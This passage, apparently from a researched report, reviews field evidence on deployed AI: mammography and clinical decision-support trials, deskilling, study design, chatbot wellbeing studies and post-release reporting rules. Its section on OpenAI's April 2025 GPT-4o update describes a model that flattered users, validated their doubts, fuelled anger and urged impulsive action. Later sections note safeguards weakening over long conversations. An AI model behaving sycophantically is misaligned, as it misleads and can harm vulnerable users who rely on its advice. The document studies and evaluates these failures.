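Radiologists with AI also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and did 44% less reading. They caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result. These differences are causal too, but they result from the whole arrangement, including the rule that sends most mammograms to a single reader. A hospital that buys the software but organises the reading differently can't assume the same result.

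The trial also doesn't show that AI-supported reading saves lives. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early helps any women whose cancer would later have become dangerous, but others might never have had symptoms, and treatment would only harm them. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

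### Better notes and unchanged outcomes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

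*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the assistant to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without it.

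Random assignment makes this a causal result, but the outcome is a surrogate measure. The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients could not be reached or did not answer. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

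A randomised trial measuring patient outcomes began in the same network four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

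After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result reversed to favour the assistant, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). This could happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another, Pipeline, had 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker, the raw percentages would make the assistant look worse than it is. The effect was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

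Notes improved in this trial as well, so the assistant clearly changes what clinicians write. Nobody has yet shown that it affects patient outcomes. The trial may understate the assistant's effect, because clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could exchange ideas, and some in the control group may have used the assistant during the earlier study.

Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the assistant, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe. But they warn that finding no difference does not prove equal safety, because they had not set a limit in advance on how large a difference they would accept, as the MASAI researchers had. The odds ratio for death or hospitalisation was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial does not rule out that the assistant nearly doubles the odds.

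### Alerts that clinicians ignore

People who get too many warnings start to dismiss them, including the ones that matter. Penda's developers encountered this problem, called alert fatigue, during testing. The assistant raised red alerts about missing details of a patient's history that clinicians at these clinics would not normally record. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger the next. Penda fixed both problems before the rollout by raising the threshold for alerts and changing what triggered them.

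Clinicians still left many alerts unresolved. Penda ran the assistant silently for the control group to count the red alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. The share in the AI group fell to 20% only after Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues.

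In the later trial, which added no incentives to use the assistant, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision justified only 28% of the time. Fatigue is one possible explanation. Korom and colleagues found others in the earlier study, such as clinicians writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

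### Accepting wrong advice

Ignoring good advice was the more common problem in Nairobi, but people also tend to go along with a system when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI.

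Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from staged cases, because researchers cannot ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients. Such an experiment is in effect a worst-case test of the doctor. It doesn't show how often automation bias harms patients, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong in use.

A hypothetical radiologist shows how the two combine. Working alone, she finds 80% of cancers. With AI, she finds 98% of the cancers it marks but only 40% of those it misses, because she searches less carefully where there is no mark. If the AI misses a share $m$ of cancers, she finds

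$$0.98(1-m) + 0.40m.$$

When the AI misses 10% of cancers, the radiologist finds 92%, many more than she would alone, even though she now overlooks more of the cancers that the AI misses. Once the AI misses more than 31%, she does worse than she would alone. A trial like MASAI measures the overall result, which can be good even when automation bias is present. If a new scanner or a software update later makes the AI less accurate, its users may not make up for the lost accuracy.

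### Do doctors lose skill?

Automation bias affects decisions made with AI, but doctors may also become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Afterwards, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

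The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

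The drop is unlikely to be chance, but it has several possible explanations besides loss of skill. On January 1, 2022, weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

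Detection also fell most where it had been highest, dropping from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre. This could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever happens in between. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, down from 28.4% of examinations before they had AI. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the software helped at all in Poland, something else must have lowered detection in the examinations done with AI too. The cause could be a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, but it could also be a change in patients or a heavier workload.

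Critics also disagree about what a real drop would mean. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, prefers the term "skill reallocation", arguing that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. The letter considers this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and it recommends regular practice with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside it, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for the software to mark something.

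In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that they meant to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions. The evidence is also mixed. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about colonoscopy with AI. Among Penda clinicians who had the assistant, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall in the control group. The clinicians with the assistant had learned to avoid the alerts, perhaps by giving better care and perhaps just by changing what they wrote.

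### Choosing a design for a field study

The Polish result is hard to interpret mainly because every centre introduced the software at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Researchers can avoid this problem in several ways.

Individual randomisation, as in MASAI, assigns each patient to a group by chance. Both groups are studied over the same period, so a suspended screening programme would affect them equally. The design is weaker when the same doctors treat both groups, because any skill they gain or lose by using AI also affects how they treat the control patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier colonoscopy trials. If AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, they would have detected less in the control groups than they otherwise would have, and the trials would have overstated the software's benefit.

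Researchers can instead randomise clinicians, as at Penda, or whole sites. Randomising sites also stops colleagues in different arms of the trial from influencing one another. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information, as with near-duplicate prompts in a benchmark. Penda's trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. If the correlation between results for the same clinician's patients were only 0.01, the design effect would be $1 + 90 \times 0.01 = 1.9$, and 9,347 patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

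In a stepped introduction (also called a stepped-wedge trial), sites get the AI system in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This design suits a hospital group that has already decided to buy the system but can't install it everywhere at once. Sánchez mentions a trial of this kind in four stroke centres.

An interrupted time series needs no control group. Researchers measure the outcome many times before and after the introduction, say every week for a year on each side, and fit

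$$Y_t = a + bt + cX_t + d(t-T)X_t,$$

where $T$ is the date of introduction and $X_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is $b$, the sudden change is $c$, and $d$ is the change in the trend. This prevents researchers from crediting AI with an improvement that was already under way. It would not have solved the Polish problem, because the screening programme stopped only weeks after the software arrived.

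In a cohort study, researchers follow people who use the system and people who don't, without deciding who uses it. Cohorts can be very large and show the system in ordinary use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes one in the German screening programme. The expert panel cites two non-randomised screening studies in which detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI. MASAI also found higher detection with AI, but in non-randomised studies, radiologists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in unrecorded ways.

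### How a stepped introduction corrects a misleading comparison

Suppose two groups of clinics plan to introduce polyp-detection software, and using it lowers doctors' unaided detection rate by one percentage point. In the second quarter, a change in referrals brings in healthier patients, which lowers detection by five points at all the clinics. Group A is randomly assigned to get the software at the start of the second quarter, and group B at the start of the third. The table shows detection in examinations done without AI.

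| Quarter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32% (no AI yet) | 28% (no AI yet) |
| Second | 26% (AI introduced) | 23% (no AI yet) |
| Third | 26% (AI in use) | 22% (AI introduced) |

Unaided detection in group A falls six points, from 32% to 26%, but a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show whether the software caused the whole fall. Comparing the groups in the second quarter is also misleading, since group A's higher rate, 26% against 23% in group B, makes exposure to AI seem to improve unaided detection.

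The stepped design combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change in the waiting group from the change in the group that got the software:

$$(26-32) - (23-28) = -6 + 5 = -1.$$

This is the true effect. The next step gives the same answer, because group B falls by one point in the third quarter while group A stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the new patients affect both groups equally and that the software has its full effect at once. But the loss of skill may well grow. If the loss were one point in the first quarter of use and three points in the second, group A would fall to 24% in the third quarter, and group B would still fall to 22%. The second step would then give $(22-23)-(24-26) = +1$, a false improvement that appears because the comparison group is also getting worse. Researchers who expect a growing effect should compare each group only with clinics that do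 not have the software yet, and keep some clinics waiting until the end.

### How long follow-up has to last

Nobody has established how quickly doctors lose skill after they start using AI. A three-month study may be long enough to detect that they look less carefully, but it can't show whether the change is temporary, stable or getting worse. A study of skill loss should probably run for at least a year, so that it covers every season, and test the doctors without AI at regular intervals. Withdrawing the AI for a while afterwards could also show whether they recover. A study of trainees would have to last for years, because they may never acquire a skill if the software does the task for them.

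The number of examinations can matter more than how long the study runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%, researchers would need about 7,700 unaided colonoscopies before the AI is introduced and another 7,700 afterwards. The four Polish centres did 795 in three months, so they would need almost two and a half years for each half of the study. Forty centres could complete each half in three months, but they would still have to wait to see a slow decline.

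Enrolling more patients can't replace waiting for outcomes that take time to appear. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the researchers finished the two-year follow-up in December 2025. Measuring deaths from breast cancer would take considerably longer. Penda's 14-day follow-up is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but too short to see whether a clinician missed diabetes.

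Measuring an effect on rare harms takes many patients. In Penda's trial, about 0.37% of control patients died or went to hospital. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take roughly 95,000 patients in each group, even without allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues also mention needing more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial. At their rate of enrolment, recruiting 190,000 patients for the two groups would have taken more than four and a half years. Penda's clinics have about 400,000 visits a year, so a study based on routine records could cover 190,000 visits in six months. It would need a reliable way of finding out who later died or went to hospital, because most patients don't answer the follow-up call.

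## Chatbots used for months: the April 2025 ChatGPT update and studies of users

Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may come back every day for months and, unlike a patient whose clinician uses AI, may have nobody else to check the advice. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), and many turn to them for emotional support. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company had tested the new version on users before releasing it, and they had liked it.

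### How a flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users when it shouldn't. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and reinforcing those that score well. The April 2025 update added scores based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

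Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model's replies without involving users. The results were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too eager to please ordinary ones.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

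Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few testers felt vaguely uneasy about it, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

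The participants in the A/B test were ordinary customers asking their own questions, so its inputs resembled those of real use far better than AdvBench's do. But OpenAI measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, which are only surrogates for whether the advice helped them. Adding participants would have made these measurements more precise without showing whether the advice helped. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

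A later, small-scale experiment also found that choosing a model by user preference would favour a sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o about a personal situation. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

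OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when the metrics look good. The second change matters more, because a sycophancy test won't detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed. The company could withdraw the update quickly because the flattery was obvious in individual replies.

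### Harms that no single reply shows

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every night after her divorce, and after three months she has stopped calling her friends. If each reply was kind and sensible, a reviewer who reads the transcripts may find nothing wrong. Detecting this kind of dependence requires asking her about the rest of her life. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews in which people's relationships with AI companions seemed to pass through familiar stages of human relationships, with reliance gradually deepening. Many of the same people also used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations, such as one with a boss, before having them, so heavy use isn't harmful in itself.

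False beliefs can build up in a similar way. Li and colleagues, in their paper on accumulative risks, point out that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible. If a man complains that his colleagues are plotting against him, a chatbot with memory may also store this as fact, then assume it is true a month later when he asks whether to resign.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so the developer's instructions compete with a growing amount of text from the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which users asked the model partway through to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. Models that had followed written instructions about how friendly to be shifted by about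 four points on a ten-point scale. The simulation was about friendliness, but a safeguard that depends on written instructions could fail in the same way.

Averages can hide such a failure. Suppose a safeguard fails in one of every 1,000 short conversations and one of every 20 very long ones, and that 1% of conversations are very long. The overall failure rate is about 0.15%, which looks fine, but a third of all failures happen in that 1%. The people who have very long conversations may also rely on the chatbot most. OpenAI found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group of users, and warned that averages across the platform might not reveal its effects. A developer could look for such failures by asking the same dangerous question after one message, 50 messages and 200 messages.

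### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different types of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, among other outcomes.

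The October 2025 revision of the study reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. An earlier summary by OpenAI had described mixed effects of voice and conversation type. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding is no better evidence of causation than one from an ordinary survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

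Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start of a month-long study, but not for later events that can increase both chatbot use and loneliness, such as a partner leaving in the second week.

According to heise online's *OpenAI study*, OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months, and heavier use again went with more signs of dependence. Because this research was observational, it also cannot show whether heavier use caused the dependence or the reverse, even with ten times as many participants.

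The lack of a significant effect in the trial is also weak evidence of safety. Each of the three modes had roughly 327 people. Without adjusting for people's starting scores, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ) and could easily miss a smaller one. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

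### Four weeks with an AI that seeks a relationship

In the largest trial so far, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and made it more or less eager to form a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. At the warm end it joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. Setting the model's manner this way made it harder for users to change through conversation than if a developer had set it with written instructions.

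The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of warmth, to emotional topics or British politics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier sessions. The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | 7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | 0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
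| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (SD) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (SD) | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People found the warm models more engaging and wanted more AI companionship afterwards, but they were no healthier. The narrow interval for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than about 0.05 SD in either direction over four weeks, which makes this null result much more informative than Fang and colleagues'.

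The appeal of the warm models also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only about four points more by the twentieth. At that rate, the difference would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions. An A/B test lasting a few days would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the warm models a month later.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and those using the warm models gave ratings six points higher. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, and faster with the warm models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

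Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether they came to like the AI more or less and whether their sadness at its absence grew or shrank. About 23% liked it less but missed it more, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. Because everyone falls into one of four groups, this one will include people whose ratings merely fluctuated, so the 23% isn't the share of users who are dependent. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

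After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. This may only mean that discussing politics helped people, because the emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

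Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout was not noticeably higher for any version of the AI.

### Three weeks of agreement

The update that OpenAI withdrew was sycophantic, which is related to being warm but not the same. When Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, it also scored higher on sycophancy tests. Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement more directly in a trial with 1,364 American adults in early 2026. Participants either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or were in a control group with no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm.

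By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.19 SD. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They found no significant effect on time spent with other people, on how understood people felt by others, or on willingness to admit they might be wrong.

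An effect of 0.20 SD is small. It means the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. Small shifts can still matter at the extremes. If satisfaction followed a bell curve and everyone's fell by 0.20 SD, the share of people below the level that used to mark the bottom 5% would rise to about 7.4%, which would be a lot of people among hundreds of millions of users. But the trial compared reported feelings after three weeks, and nobody knows whether the difference would grow or fade, or whether it leads to anything worse than a lower score.

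Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human relationships seem worse when compared with an AI that is always understanding. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13 points. The explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect, because the researchers chose which chatbot people used but could not directly control how understood they felt. Across the three chatbot groups, 84% of participants finished all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

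### Why the trials disagree

Fang and colleagues found no effect of the voice or topic they assigned, Kirk and colleagues found more attachment but no change in health, and Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction. These results are compatible. Voice and topic may matter less than whether the chatbot agrees with its users. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about satisfaction with recent social contact, which probably changes faster than the depression, anxiety and loneliness that Kirk and colleagues measured. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose conversations in which agreement was likely to do harm, whereas half of Kirk and colleagues' British participants debated policy.

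Differences in sample size also explain some of the disagreements between studies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied 183 people. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.41 SD, which is twice the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found. A trial this small can therefore find no effect without contradicting a larger trial that finds a small one.

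None of the three larger trials lasted more than four weeks, and their participants talked to the AI because researchers paid them to. A person who turns to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake may react differently. The Oxford Internet Institute is planning a randomised trial that will last several months.

### Following people for a year

Surveys can run for longer because they let people use whatever chatbots they like. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. When researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly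 predict feeling less connected later. Because the results depended on the measure, the study does not settle whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use.

Many participants also missed surveys. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. If 200 of 1,000 users became lonelier over the year, and 30% of those stayed in the study compared with 50% of everyone else, the study would end with 460 people. Of those, 60 (13%) would be lonelier, although the true share is 20%.

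The possible error depends on how many people leave. If a share $c$ of participants finish, and a share $x$ of the finishers are worse off, the true share lies between

$$cx \quad\text{and}\quad cx + (1-c).$$

With 46% finishing and 13% of them worse off, the true share could be from 6% to 60%. With 91% finishing, as in the British trial, it would be between 12% and 21%. The lower figure in each range applies if everyone who left was fine, and the higher figure if everyone who left was worse off. Researchers can narrow these ranges by using the surveys that people did complete, but only by assuming that the missing answers resemble the ones they have.

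The chatbots also change during a long study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. ChatGPT users surveyed every four months would be talking to a different version each time. The trials avoided this by keeping the model the same throughout, but their results then apply to a model that developers may already have replaced. Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 trial, for example, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more eager to form a relationship, with scores rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

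A provider could run a long study with a fair comparison by randomly keeping some consenting users on a calmer version for a year while updating the rest as usual. This would measure the effect of an update policy rather than of any single version, but an update policy is what most users experience.

### What figures on users in crisis measure

Providers sometimes publish estimates of the share of their users who show signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis in a given week. People can easily mistake this figure, called the prevalence, for the number of users the product has harmed.

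The share of a chatbot's users who are in crisis doesn't show whether the chatbot harms or helps them. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 10 million weekly users are in crisis, a prevalence of 0.1%. Without the chatbot, the number might have been 8,000, which would mean it harmed some users, or 12,000, which would mean it helped. People in distress may also seek out a chatbot because it's free and always available, so even a service that treats them well can have a high prevalence. Comparing users with the general population doesn't show the chatbot's effect either, because users differ from other people in age and many other ways.

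Counts of users in crisis are uncertain when software produces them. If 10,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users are in crisis, and the software recognises 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will flag 8,000 people correctly and about 9,990 by mistake. The provider would report that 0.18% of users are in crisis, when the true share is 0.1%. The software would also miss anyone who never mentions the crisis to the chatbot. When the published figure falls after an update, fewer users may be in crisis, or the provider may have changed the detection software, or people may have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

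These figures are still worth publishing because they show how many people are exposed to the risk. If 10,000 users a week are in crisis and the chatbot answers such people dangerously 2% of the time in tests, about 200 people a week would get a dangerous answer even if each asked only once. A provider needs a comparison to find out whether the chatbot makes crises more common. It could introduce a new safeguard to groups of users in random order and follow up those who had agreed to take part, as hospitals can do with an alert.

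### Matching the evidence to the role

Li and colleagues propose that providers state what their safety evidence covers: which outputs and patterns of use they tested, on which people, with which settings, and how long they followed those people. Settings matter because, over several sessions, a chatbot with memory may behave differently from the same model without it. Simulated users can help testers look for bad patterns, but Li and colleagues warn that distress in a simulated user is not evidence about distress in a real person.

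A statement based on the British trial might read: "Over four weeks of short weekday conversations, British adults who used the warm version had the same average emotional health as those who used the cold one, to within 0.05 SD." This doesn't cover the second month, children, or people who talk to the chatbot for three hours a night, but it is specific enough that a buyer would know to ask about them.

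Li and colleagues answer the objection that long studies cost money and delay useful products by proposing that the evidence be in proportion to the role a provider offers. A tool that summarises documents wouldn't need a year-long study of its users' friendships, but a companion designed for daily use would need evidence about sustained use. They don't ask for proof that there are no long-term harms, and they would let providers try easily reversible safeguards while the evidence is being gathered.

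This is sensible, but people may not use a product for the role its provider advertises. A third of the participants Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. They mostly reported using general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship. OpenAI said after the April update that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, and that many more people were asking for it than a year before. If the required evidence depended on advertising alone, the products most widely used for emotional support would need the least. Providers can see from their logs how people use a product, and should set the length of their studies accordingly.

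Studying use that closely puts privacy at risk, because a provider has to keep and analyse people's most private conversations with its chatbot to detect a harmful pattern over months. Li and colleagues want limits on how much data providers collect and how long they keep it. Trials with volunteers need less of this data than monitoring every user does, because volunteers know what the researchers will read and can tell them how they are doing.

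## What regulators and standards bodies require after release

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and OpenAI chose to explain how a flattering model had passed its checks. A law can require companies to collect field data and give it to a regulator. The table compares four sets of rules that require reports of harm after release.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Records to keep |
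|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Incident records, for at least five years |
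| US medical-device rules | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action | The federal regulator, which publishes reports | Incident files, for at least two years |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials, in confidence | Unredacted copies of published documents, for five years |

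None of these rules requires an incident report to state how much the system was used, such as the number of patients or sessions. The federal crash-reporting order for driverless cars does not require this either, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that choose to disclose their mileage.

### Europe's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors diagnose disease. Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds and, for most of the uses the Act lists, certifies its own compliance.

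Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows a plan to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life after release and checks that it still meets the Act's requirements. No other rule in the table comes closer to requiring field data. But a provider might measure a diagnostic tool's accuracy every month and never learn whether patients got better treatment. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because the records that could explain a harm may be gone if it takes a year to surface.

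Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must itself investigate serious incidents. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

Nobody knows yet how well the two articles work, because in 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

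Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta declined to sign, sets deadlines in days for these reports. Signatories also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and to give independent evaluators access to their models after release.

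### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the American market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The manufacturer usually supports this claim with accuracy tests rather than a trial that measures patient outcomes.

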